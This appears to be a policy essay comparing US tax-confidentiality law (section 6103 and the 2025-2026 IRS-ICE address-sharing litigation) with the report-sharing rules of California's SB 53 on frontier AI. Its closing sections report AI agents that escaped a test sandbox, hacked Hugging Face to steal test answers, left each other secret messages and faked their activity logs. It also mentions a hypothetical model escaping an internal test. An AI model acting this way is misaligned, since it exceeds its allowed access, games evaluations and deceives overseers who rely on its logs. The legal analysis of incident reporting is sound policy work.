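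An intelligence agency generally cannot make the written request itself. The official who signs it must hold a Senate-confirmed post in the Justice or Treasury Department, or be the director of the Secret Service, and must be responsible for collecting and analyzing intelligence about terrorism. The director of the NSA could not sign one, though the FBI's director, who works within the Justice Department, probably could. After a qualifying official asks, the IRS may send the information to staff at "other Federal intelligence agencies" who are working on the matter. Those staff can learn a person's name, address and taxpayer number, and what banks and employers reported, without a court order, but they need one to see the return.

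The IRS has more freedom to refuse these requests than ordinary criminal ones, because under the terrorism provisions it "may" disclose rather than "shall". In practice, a tax official might find it hard to refuse after an attack.

Congress set the terrorism procedures to expire at the end of 2003. It let them lapse, then revived them in October 2004, when it also widened the police procedure by adding the clause on taxpayer identity. It extended the procedures in 2005 and 2006, let them lapse again at the end of 2007, and made them permanent in October 2008. The expiry dates forced Congress to reconsider the exceptions several times, but it ended up widening one and removing the deadline for all of them.

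### What the official counts reveal

The zeros in the table suggest that the IRS did not routinely use the terrorism exceptions to share tax information with the intelligence agencies, at least in 2020. But one year is weak evidence, especially about the period just after the attacks. Investigators may also have had little need for the special procedures, because terrorism is a crime and they can often use the ordinary criminal ones. Some of the 23,788 disclosures in ordinary criminal cases may therefore have concerned terrorism.

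The figure of 23,788 counts disclosures, not people. The IRS generally counts one disclosure for each record about one taxpayer for one tax year, so three transcripts of the same person's account for the same year count as three. Section 6103 requires the public report to give the number of requests and of taxpayers affected, but the published table gives only disclosures. The IRS also combined all disclosures under ordinary criminal court orders into one line "to simplify the report", so the report does not show how many went directly to the FBI or the Drug Enforcement Administration.

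Even so, these reports are far better than anything available for the wartime census. A sudden rise in written requests would appear in the next annual report. But the report could not show whether each request was lawful, and it would omit any disclosure that the IRS had failed to record.

Criminal and intelligence uses also account for a tiny share of disclosures. The IRS counted about 13.9 billion disclosures in 2020, of which 12.1 billion went to state tax agencies and 1.6 billion to the Census Bureau. The Agriculture Department, whose interest in farmers' returns had helped to provoke the 1976 law, received about two million for its census of farms. It had access under an exception that Congress wrote for that census, rather than by presidential order, as before.

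### How the list grows

As the Agriculture Department's case illustrates, section 6103's closed list means that an agency not on it has to persuade Congress, which acts in public. Under a general promise of secrecy, the agency could argue that its purpose is compatible with the promise, and a sympathetic official could agree in private. Section 6103 also permits only disclosures authorized by the tax code itself, so a vaguely worded surveillance law elsewhere should not override it by accident. This protection may not be complete. Congress required senior FBI approval for Patriot Act orders seeking tax returns, so it evidently thought such orders could reach at least some copies, perhaps those held by accountants.

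Agencies have often persuaded Congress to give them access to tax data. According to TEI, an association of corporate tax executives, the 1976 law allowed disclosure in "13 limited circumstances", which matches the number of subsections from (c) to (o) in section 6103. There are still 13, but the subsection on disclosure for purposes other than tax administration now has paragraphs numbered up to 22. By the end of 2020, more than 70 later statutes had amended section 6103, some only to correct names and cross-references. Congress has opened tax data to help find blood donors who may carry the AIDS virus, recover student grants, set Medicare premiums and deny passports to people with large tax debts. By February 2026, the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* also listed tribal child-support agencies among the recipients bound by its ban on disclosure.

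These exceptions are easier to add than to remove, partly because most have a sensible purpose. Each releases a little data to solve a real problem, and the loss of confidentiality is spread across everyone who files a return. In 2000 the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation recommended repealing some of them. The Treasury Department opposed repealing the one that helps agencies find people who owe the government money, and that exception is still in the law.

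Officials and courts can also widen an exception without an amendment, through how they interpret its words. The clause on taxpayer identity is the most important example. Under a narrow reading, it only lets the IRS attach a name and address to other information that investigators need, such as a bank's report, while a broad reading lets investigators request the address alone. The broad reading fits poorly with another exception, which requires a court order and a felony arrest warrant before the IRS opens a return to help find a fugitive, but the text of the written-request provision does not clearly rule it out. A federal appeals court accepted the broad reading in February 2026, in litigation over addresses for immigration enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

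The intelligence exception contains a similar ambiguity. It lists intelligence collection, intelligence analysis and investigation, followed by the words "concerning any terrorist incident, threat, or activity". A lawyer for an intelligence agency could argue that this phrase limits only "investigation", so that any intelligence work qualifies. That argument should fail, because the written request must separately explain why the information may be relevant to terrorism. An official who wanted to stretch the exception to cover, say, foreign economic espionage would therefore have to misread two provisions.

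## Tax addresses for immigration enforcement, 2025–2026

The broad reading of the taxpayer-identity clause got its first large test in 2025, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Department of Homeland Security agency that arrests and deports people, asked the IRS for hundreds of thousands of addresses. The IRS refused three times, but in August 2025 it sent ICE the addresses of 47,289 people. Federal judges in Washington and Massachusetts have since found that the IRS probably broke the law.

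The IRS has these addresses because everyone who earns income in the United States owes tax on it, whatever their immigration status. People who cannot get a Social Security number file under a number the IRS issues. When the IRS proposed those numbers in 1995, it told the public they were for tax use only and that section 6103 kept the information from other agencies. Judge Talwani (2026), in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, found that millions of noncitizens file in reliance on that assurance and pay tens of billions of dollars in taxes.

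### Three refusals

ICE made its first request on 18 February 2025, seeking help to find about 700,000 people under final removal orders. It asked for their addresses, Social Security numbers and internet data, and for information about their relatives, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The IRS decided the request did not meet the legal conditions. Its staff manual classed requests for addresses alone as invalid, because section 6103 requires the requester to supply the taxpayer's address. A 1999 IRS memorandum had taken the view that Congress would have to change the law before the immigration service could have tax information.

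A month after ICE's request, on 20 March, President Trump signed an executive order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It told agency heads to share unclassified records with one another and to give full and prompt access to officials whom he or they designated. The order applied only as far as the law allowed, so it could not authorize disclosures that section 6103 prohibited. It also gave agencies thirty days to withdraw internal guidance that impeded sharing, and the manual's rule on addresses was such guidance. The IRS deleted the rule on 17 April. The timing fits the order's deadline, but an agreement that the IRS had made with ICE ten days earlier explains the deletion equally well.

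Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem signed that agreement, a memorandum of understanding, on 7 April. Deportation is a civil process, but the exception they wanted to use covers only crimes. The memorandum therefore relied on a statute that makes it a crime to willfully stay more than 90 days after a final removal order. TaxProf Blog's *ICE and the IRS* quotes a Politico report that called this a "workaround".

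The memorandum required ICE to give each person's name and address, the tax period, the crime, the date of the removal order, specific reasons for the request and the officers working on the case. The IRS had to check every request and return any that did not meet these requirements. Despite these safeguards, Melanie Krause, the acting IRS commissioner, resigned in protest, as Bramwell's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026) reports that the agreement led multiple IRS officials to quit.

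On 5 June, ICE made its next request, covering 7,615,279 people it described as "the full alien population". ICE could not supply an address for all of them or say which tax years it wanted, and it said its primary goal was to add the latest addresses to its data. The IRS rejected the request two days later. On 24 June, ICE tried again with about 7.3 million records. This time the IRS listed four missing items: a written request from the head of the agency, specific reasons, the names of the investigators, and a promise to use the addresses only for criminal cases.

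Three days later, ICE sent a letter asking for about 1.28 million addresses. IRS staff were waiting for approval from the official who had directed the legal review of the previous request. A Treasury official then called and told them to get approval from a different IRS official, who gave it the same day. That official may have acted in good faith, since ICE had by then supplied more of what the memorandum required. But an internal legal review offers little protection if the people seeking approval can choose the reviewer.

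### How the matching worked

The IRS did not review 1.28 million requests one at a time. It built an automated procedure, which the Congressional Research Service and Talwani describe in enough detail to reconstruct:

1. ICE sent a file of about 1.28 million people, with spaces for each person's name, taxpayer number and address.
2. The IRS removed people who had not overstayed a removal order by more than 90 days, because they could not have committed the crime that ICE had cited.
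3. It compared the remaining entries with its own records by two methods. The main one looked for the same first name, last name and taxpayer number. It ignored the address, except that the address space had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a zip code.
4. Where an entry matched, the IRS added the person's last known address to its reply.
5. On 7 August 2025 it sent ICE 47,289 addresses, enough for less than 4% of the people requested.

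The main method produced 42,695 of the 47,289 addresses, or 90.3%. After sending the addresses, the IRS discovered that some of ICE's entries had read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street name or number. Dottie Romo, the IRS's chief risk and control officer, estimated in a sworn declaration that such entries made up less than 5% of the total, or fewer than 2,400 people.

The two figures count different failures. The IRS admitted the smaller one, in which ICE had supplied no usable address. Romo estimated that there were fewer than 2,400 such cases. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who wrote the district court's opinion in *Center for Taxpayer Rights*, counted the cases in which the IRS had not checked whether the address that ICE supplied was the taxpayer's. She ruled in February 2026 that the IRS had violated the tax code "approximately 42,695 times" (Lucas, 2026, *Courts Split on Role IRS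 Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*).

In the IRS's defense, a name and Social Security number probably identify someone better than an old address does, so most of the addresses likely belong to the people ICE was looking for. Talwani worried about mistaken arrests because many immigrants share surnames and homes, and nearly half of Korean Americans have one of three surnames. Matching by Social Security number reduces that risk. But Bramwell explains that the address rule is also meant to limit access to people the government has already identified. An agency that must supply an address for each person has to do some investigating before it turns to the tax files.

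Section 6103 also restricts who may receive the information, and the government's account was hard to reconcile with the law. The government told the court in Washington that a single ICE employee had received all 47,000 or so results. ICE's request named an assistant director in its enforcement division, which implied that he was personally investigating everyone on the list. But the file went to a technology division, which compared it with ICE's own records, found about 33,000 updated addresses, and then made the data available to another team. ICE said the file was later stored on the government computer of someone it called the "lead architect", and that only that person had access. Talwani noted that ICE had not named the architect or made clear whether this was an employee or an outside contractor.

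If the 33,000 figure is right, about 70% of the addresses told ICE something new. This shows why ICE had persisted through three refusals.

### The rulings side by side

Three groups of plaintiffs sued, and courts issued five main rulings. All five were preliminary, meaning the judges decided who was likely to win and what should happen in the meantime.

| Date | Court and case | What the judges examined | Result |
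|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | District court in Washington, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos* | The memorandum as written | No injunction |
| 21 November 2025 | District court in Washington, *Center for Taxpayer Rights* | The August transfer | The IRS may share only in strict compliance with section 6103 |
| 5 February 2026 | District court in Massachusetts, *Community Economic Development Center* | ICE's use and storage of the addresses | ICE may not look at, copy or use them |
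| 24 February 2026 | D.C. Circuit, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos* | The memorandum as written | Refusal of an injunction upheld |
| 8 September 2026 | D.C. Circuit, *Center for Taxpayer Rights* | The matching procedure | Injunction against the IRS upheld |

In the first of its two decisions, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted the broad reading of the taxpayer-identity clause and rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the IRS could not send an address alone. Judge Edwards (2026), in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, thought the text clearly required the IRS to disclose an address when it receives a valid request.

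The plaintiffs objected that this made no sense, because an agency needs an address to ask for one. Edwards replied that the law does not require the address in the request to be current. An investigator can send an old address and ask for the latest, or check that the one she has is still right.

The plaintiffs' best evidence was a 1982 report by the congressional committee that settled the wording of a tax bill. The committee intended the IRS to treat a taxpayer's identity as protected information unless the requester also wanted something else, which is almost exactly the limit the plaintiffs sought. Edwards acknowledged the passage but held that it could not override clear statutory text. He also cited a 1981 Senate Armed Services Committee report, which assumed that investigators could use the exception to find men who had broken the draft-registration law. For drafters of confidentiality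 clauses, the ruling shows that a court may not enforce a limit that appears only in a committee report.

Edwards also limited his ruling for the government. He wrote that the exception does not permit "freewheeling disclosure", and he declined to rule on anything the agencies had done after they completed the memorandum. The government had told the court that the IRS would not answer a request that lacked the taxpayer's name and address. Thirteen days before the decision, it had to report that the IRS had done so. Edwards wrote that he expected the IRS to keep to its representations from then on.

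*Center for Taxpayer Rights* was about what the IRS actually did. In September, Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote for a unanimous panel that the matching procedure probably violated section 6103 in at least two ways. It did not require ICE to supply the taxpayer's address, and it did not limit disclosure to people "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal case. Public Citizen, an advocacy group whose lawyers had worked on the *Centro* case, adds that the procedure let ICE omit why the information was relevant. The judges called this kind of automated processing a "far cry" from how agencies are supposed to share tax data, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

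The two decisions are consistent. Under *Centro*, the IRS must disclose an address when it gets a proper request, and under *Center for Taxpayer Rights*, the 2025 requests were not proper. Judge Patricia Millett joined both decisions. The Massachusetts ruling came before *Centro* but is also consistent with it, because Talwani found that the disclosure broke the law even if addresses had only the weaker protection that the D.C. Circuit later gave them.

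Lucas called the February rulings "somewhat conflicting", and some of the reasoning does conflict. Kollar-Kotelly and Talwani both faulted the IRS for reversing a long-standing policy without explanation. In *Centro*, the D.C. Circuit held that once judges have settled what a statute means, it no longer matters whether the agency explained its change of policy. That argument against the IRS now looks weak, at least in Washington. Talwani also suspended the memorandum, whereas the D.C. Circuit later held that a court could not review it because it had no legal effect of its own. Appeals courts in other regions do not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, so this disagreement may continue.

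### The government's case

The government won its most important argument, that the law allows the IRS to disclose an address with no other tax information and without a judge's approval. The law also sets no limit on the number of people in a request. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026) reports that government counsel acknowledged sharing on this scale was unprecedented, but the lack of precedent does not make it unlawful. If ICE had sent real addresses and named the officer investigating each person, the IRS would probably have had to comply.

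On who could receive the data, the government argued that an officer's own work on a case can begin with "a high-level view of agency data". That may be true of an analyst who begins a fraud inquiry by studying a spreadsheet, but the argument fails here because ICE, in its own declaration, described the assistant director as overseeing and managing other people's cases. Talwani also found nothing to show that ICE had opened specific criminal investigations into the people on the list before it asked for their addresses.

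Talwani also saw a problem that would remain even if the right people received the data. ICE's officers gather evidence first and decide afterwards whether to recommend prosecution or only deport the person. An officer who had learned an address for a possible prosecution would still know it when choosing deportation instead. The rule that tax information is "solely" for a criminal case depends on an agency being able to keep its criminal and civil work apart, and she doubted that this part of ICE could.

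The government also disputed whether the plaintiffs had suffered any harm that entitled them to sue. In its brief in the Massachusetts appeal, it argued that the memorandum covers only people under final removal orders and that fears of misidentification are "speculative theories", Thomson Reuters reports. This argument is reasonable for citizens who merely share a surname with someone on the list. It is weaker for people whom the government has ordered removed but allowed to stay for now, because some of them could have been in ICE's file even though they cannot have committed the crime it cited.

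Homeland Security argued more broadly that agencies need to share information to find out who is in the country and to enforce "long-neglected criminal laws". In court, the government added that the injunction obstructed investigations because it required the IRS to give notice before new disclosures. The D.C. Circuit judges called this "weak sauce", because the IRS could file the notices under seal. They described the complaint about law enforcement as "a gripe with Congress, not the court". If the conditions in section 6103 are too slow for mass deportation, Congress can change them, as it changed the confidentiality rules for the census in 1942.

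The First Circuit heard argument in the government's appeal from the Massachusetts ruling on 7 October 2026. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's use of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

### Which words held

The sharing was stopped by the statute's requirements on the "address of the taxpayer" and the staff "personally and directly engaged", and a court could check whether both were met. The limit on purpose was much easier to satisfy on paper, because ICE could cite one criminal statute for 1.28 million people. Talwani did examine whether ICE's stated purpose was accurate, but she had sworn declarations about how ICE worked, which a tax official processing a request would not normally have.

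This wording would protect AI companies less well. No one can personally investigate 1.28 million people, but one FBI agent could truthfully claim to be investigating every large AI developer in the country. In the tax case, the problem was clear from the number of requests, whereas an AI regulator would have to judge whether a single, plausible-looking request was honest.

### Six months in ICE's hands

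The first lawsuits began in February and March 2025, months before any addresses were shared, but the courts were slow to act. A judge in Washington declined to block the program while it was known only from news reports and then from a memorandum. Kollar-Kotelly stopped further sharing 106 days after the August transfer. She could not give orders to ICE because the plaintiffs had not sued it, so she told Bessent to notify ICE of the limits on the data it already held. Talwani barred ICE from using the addresses 182 days after it received them, and required it to deliver a copy of her order to whoever had the computer that stored them.

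ICE maintained that it had used the data only for the comparison, and Talwani's opinion does not identify anyone ICE arrested as a result. The damage over those six months may therefore have been limited. But an intelligence agency that found a software flaw in a company's incident report would have had ample time to exploit it, and no injunction could have reversed that.

### How the error came to light

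The lawsuits made most of this public. In October 2025 the government had to file its internal records in *Center for Taxpayer Rights*, and these showed the refusals and the telephone call about who should approve the request. The Washington Post first reported the problem of incomplete addresses, citing three people familiar with the matter, and the IRS confirmed it to the courts on 11 February 2026. Six days later, the IRS asked the D.C. Circuit to lift the injunction anyway (Bloomberg Government, *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*, 2026).

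This was far quicker than the 64 years it took to prove that the Census Bureau had handed over the Washington list. The annual count of tax disclosures, which Congress created in 1976 as a formal safeguard, played no visible part. It might eventually have shown a rise in written requests, but it could not have shown that ICE had entered "Unknown Address".

### Trust and punishment

The tax case is evidence against relying on an argument made by supporters of confidentiality laws, that a government will keep its promises because it needs people to keep reporting. The government went ahead with sharing addresses even though it risked losing revenue from noncitizens who file. Some people do seem to have become less willing to file, as the argument predicts. The Massachusetts plaintiffs described members who were afraid to file, and one group that helps immigrants with their taxes reported lower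 revenue because it was preparing fewer returns. But these groups had to show harm in order to sue, and their experience is not a measure of how far filing has fallen nationally.

Neither the rulings nor the Congressional Research Service's account of September 2026 mentions a prosecution or any disciplinary action. Eight senators wrote to the agencies, and Democrats on the House tax committee asked the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration to investigate. When members questioned the IRS's chief executive at a hearing in March, he mostly declined to comment because of the litigation. The Justice Department, which would have to bring any criminal charges, was defending the sharing in court. Krause and the others known to have left over the agreement had objected to it.

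Taxpayers could seek damages instead. At the legal minimum of $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, 42,695 violations would cost the government about $42.7 million. But the people affected would have to come forward, and those facing deportation have good reason not to. The government could also argue that it had misread the law in good faith. Pillard's opinion may make that defense harder to use if the IRS repeats the procedure. She wrote that the IRS is "on notice twice over" about its disclosures in 2025, and that the government and its staff face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for willful violations.

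## California's SB 53

Unlike Section 6103, which gave the judges in the tax cases conditions they could check, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets almost none. It keeps companies' reports from the public, but state officials who have considered the risks may send most of the reports to any part of the federal government.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

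### What the state receives

Most reports under SB 53 go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. Members of the public can also report incidents, but OES has to review only the developers' reports.

LawAI lists the four kinds of event that count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or copies them out, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
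- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law defines such a risk, roughly, as one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

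Norwick's escaped model injured two patients, so Norwick would have to report the incident under SB 53. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Norwick could have left out the logs and the note about its engineer.

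OES cannot pass on logs it never received, which may be the best protection in the law. But the missing logs also make the reports less useful for safety. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that officials should learn how a company built its test environment, how it detected the breach and whether it had missed earlier warnings.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force, within 24 hours. The police could therefore learn about the hospital incident two weeks before OES does. The section's public-records exemption covers incident reports submitted to OES, so it would not protect what Norwick told the police.

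Large developers also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Under SB 53, employees can take warnings to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. The law does not specify which federal authority, and an employee who goes straight to one bypasses California's confidentiality rules. The Attorney General also runs a whistleblower hotline and must refer calls to the appropriate government body for possible investigation.

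| | Incident reports | Internal-use summaries | Employee reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files them | Frontier developers and the public | Large frontier developers | Staff who handle the risk of critical incidents |
| Who in government receives them | OES | OES | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Exempt from state public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open only to staff who need to know | If they concern internal use | Yes | No |
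| Listed in the transmission clause | Yes | No | Yes |

### What the transmission clause allows

Under the transmission clause, OES and the Attorney General each "may transmit" incident reports and employee reports to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies".

Because the clause uses "may", OES can refuse or grant the NSA's request for the hospital report. The NSA would not have to put the request in writing, give a purpose or show any evidence. The clause requires state agencies to be "appropriate" to receive a report but does not limit federal recipients in this way. Section 6103 specifies which federal officials may see a tax file and for what purposes, whereas "the federal government" in SB 53 covers the Pentagon and ICE as well as any office that works on AI safety.

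Before sending a report, officials must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The most natural reading is that national security weighs against sending, because a description of an unrepaired software flaw is dangerous if it leaks, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. The section's rule for the annual summary of incidents that OES must produce for the Legislature and the Governor supports this reading. OES must leave out anything that would compromise the same four interests, so in that rule national security can only be a reason to withhold.

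A security agency could still use the factor to argue for disclosure. Suppose the NSA tells OES that a foreign government may be exploiting the flaw in Norwick's report. Withholding the report would then also carry a national-security risk. An emergency-services official would struggle to dispute the claim and might well send the report. Doing so would comply with the statute, which imposes a ban for the annual summary but only requires officials to consider the risks before transmitting a report.

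Arnold and Llerena think officials should often send such information. They argue that states lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national-security threats, and that information does little good in an agency that cannot act on it. They have a point, especially about software flaws, which someone has to repair. But they support sharing only if confidentiality "can be maintained", and SB 53 does little to maintain it after a report leaves the state.

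The section does not limit what a recipient may do with a report. It doesn't require officials to notify the developer, keep a log of what they sent or delete old files, and it sets no penalty for an official who wrongly shares a report. The law firm O'Melveny explains that the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply to large developers. The section also doesn't address compulsory process, so it lacks an immunity like the one Congress gave education records in 1994.

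SB 53 gives even less attention to the people named in a report than to the company, and it does not include their privacy and safety among the risks that officials must consider. The Attorney General could send a federal agency an employee's warning with the employee's name attached and still satisfy the transmission clause, though the state's general privacy law might offer the employee some protection.

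SB 53 also lacks a purpose limitation. In the legislative findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after companies release it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Using a report to break into a foreign network would serve neither aim, but the findings do not bind the agency that receives the report, and the transmission clause does not restrict the purposes for which the agency may use it.

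### Whether silence protects the internal-use summaries

The transmission clause does not cover the summaries of internal-use assessments, which a security agency may want most. Arnold and Llerena expect companies' internal models to be more capable than their public ones, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards.

There is a good argument that the omission forbids OES to share the summaries. When legislators list some records and leave out others, courts often infer that the omission was deliberate. The bill's history supports that inference. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the final amendments introduced the duty to file summaries and added the summaries to the public-records exemption. The drafters evidently considered where the summaries belonged, yet did not add them to the transmission clause. The law also requires developers to submit the summaries "confidentially"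 and OES to limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know".

The opposing argument is that the section does not expressly forbid sharing. "Personnel" is not limited to OES's own staff, so an official could decide that an FBI analyst needs to know. Reading the omission as a ban would also keep the summaries from the Governor, and it would be strange for his own emergency office to withhold information about a catastrophic risk from him. A court might conclude that the clause confirms a power to share some reports without prohibiting the sharing of others. In *St. Regis*, the Supreme Court refused to infer a confidentiality rule that Congress had not written, though California's courts need not read a state law the same way.

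The first reading is better, because a need-to-know rule would mean little if OES could send the summaries anywhere. Arnold and Llerena also read some state laws, such as Illinois's, as restricting the sharing of these assessments, which they find "confusing". But OES would be the first to interpret the clause, and in private, so a developer could sue over that interpretation only if it found out about it.

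The need-to-know rule covers "any reports related to internal use", which is broad enough to include some incident reports. Norwick's model escaped from an internal test, so the rule should limit who at OES can open the report about the hospital. OES could still send that report to the NSA, because the transmission clause expressly allows it.

### Sharing under the public-records law

The California Public Records Act, from which SB 53 exempts all three kinds of report, also makes it easier for agencies to share records with each other. An agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public normally loses the right to withhold it from others. Under a provision that Counsel Stack reproduces, the agency keeps that right if it gives the record to another government agency that agrees to treat it as confidential. OES can therefore send a report to the FBI on those terms without newspapers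 gaining the right to demand it from the state.

The provision attaches two conditions to such sharing. The head of the receiving agency must authorize in writing anyone who obtains the information, and the agency may use it only for purposes "consistent with existing law". The first condition would create a record of who was authorized, though the receiving agency would hold it. The second excludes very little, since lawful prosecution and lawful foreign surveillance would both satisfy it.

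California would also struggle to enforce either condition against a federal agency. Both are part of a rule about when the state loses an exemption, so the most obvious consequence of a breach would be that the public could see the report, which would punish Norwick for the agency's conduct. Because SB 53's exemption names only California's public records act, the confidentiality of the agency's copy would depend on the exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act.

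### An emergency office with a security role

An earlier version of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, but legislators made OES the recipient instead. LawAI notes that OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior, and this may encourage candor, as it does when American pilots report near misses to NASA.

OES is much closer to the security agencies than that comparison suggests. It has a Homeland Security Division and runs the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for sharing information about cyberattacks. Developers file their SB 53 reports through a portal linked from the center's web page. According to LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025), state law requires the center to include representatives of the FBI, the Secret Service, the Coast Guard and the federal Department of Homeland Security. The state's Highway Patrol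 and Military Department also have representatives there.

None of this proves that an FBI agent can open Norwick's report. A link on a web page does not establish who reads the submissions. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* describes the center as a joint effort with three state bodies, so the federal representatives may play a smaller part than the statute implies.

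The more serious problem is that the center must work closely with Homeland Security, including by sharing "cyber threat information" that it receives from private companies. SB 53's transmission clause covers reports, but the flaw that Norwick's model exploited is also cyber threat information. An official at the center could describe the flaw to Homeland Security over the phone without transmitting a report.

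Often that would be right, because other hospitals may run the same software. The center's statute also requires it to share information in a way that "preserves business confidentiality". But the description could reach an intelligence agency before the software's maker repairs the flaw.

On 3 October 2025, four days after SB 53 became law, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 979, which sets a much stricter rule for the same center. It requires the center to produce a "playbook" by January 2027 for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats. Companies that sell AI services to the state will have to take part. The information they share "shall not be transmitted or shared, except to state employees and state contractors" whom the state has approved to receive it. This restriction applies regardless of any other law, and the exception for state employees does not cover the FBI's representative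 at the center.

If Norwick sold AI services to California and disclosed the flaw under the playbook, state law would keep the disclosure from the FBI. OES could, however, immediately send the FBI an incident report in which Norwick described the same flaw. The playbook rule covers only threat indicators and defensive measures, has no stated penalty, and could hinder efforts to warn the software's maker, but it bars sharing between agencies, which SB 53 does not.

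In August 2026 the Governor of California (2026) directed agencies to set up an AI Cyber Defense Program at the center to find vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. The program's staff will have good defensive reasons to want developers' incident reports.

### Reporting to a federal body instead

SB 53 lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. OES must first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as that standard. The standard must set reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard satisfies California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it does so. This option does not replace the internal-use summaries, which a different section requires.

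Letting companies comply through a federal standard spares them from filing the same report twice, which was also a purpose of the Federal Reports Act of 1942. But the federal standard does not have to require any report to California, so OES might never receive one, and its access limits and duty to consider risks would not apply. The body that receives the reports also does not have to be civilian.

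The option would also let California penalize developers that do not meet a federal demand. Once a developer has chosen the federal standard, failing to meet it violates SB 53. The White House task force that told Anthropic notification was "not optional" named no penalty. But if the task force published its requirements as guidance and OES designated them, a large developer that had opted in and then kept an incident from the task force could owe California up to $1 million.

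That is unlikely while Newsom and the Trump administration are openly at odds over AI. A developer can also withdraw its declaration, and OES must revoke a designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions. But those conditions concern how strict the standard is and what it is for, so OES would not have to revoke the designation if the federal body began passing reports to prosecutors.

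OES does not appear to have designated a federal standard so far, and it has had few options. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that companies have no federal duty to report on internal models or incidents. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would require risk disclosures for leading models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. If Congress passed it with a duty to report incidents, OES could consider designating it.

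### Reports and incidents in 2026

By early December 2026 no developer was publicly known to have filed an incident report under SB 53, but the law keeps these reports secret, so OES may have received some. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported. OES's first annual summary, which will contain only anonymized totals, is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's register of agency reports shows none filed yet in its entry for *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

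Enforcement is just as hard to observe. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the allegation. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The law's biggest test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

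The incident caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so it was probably reportable only if it qualified as deception. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think it is harder to meet the requirement that the deception show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

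Snow's answer was therefore defensible, but he gave it before important evidence came out. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents' behavior. Mission Local, citing METR, reports that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception stronger than it was in July. OES could have better judged whether the threshold was met if it had been able to demand those logs itself, though it would then have had to keep them safe.

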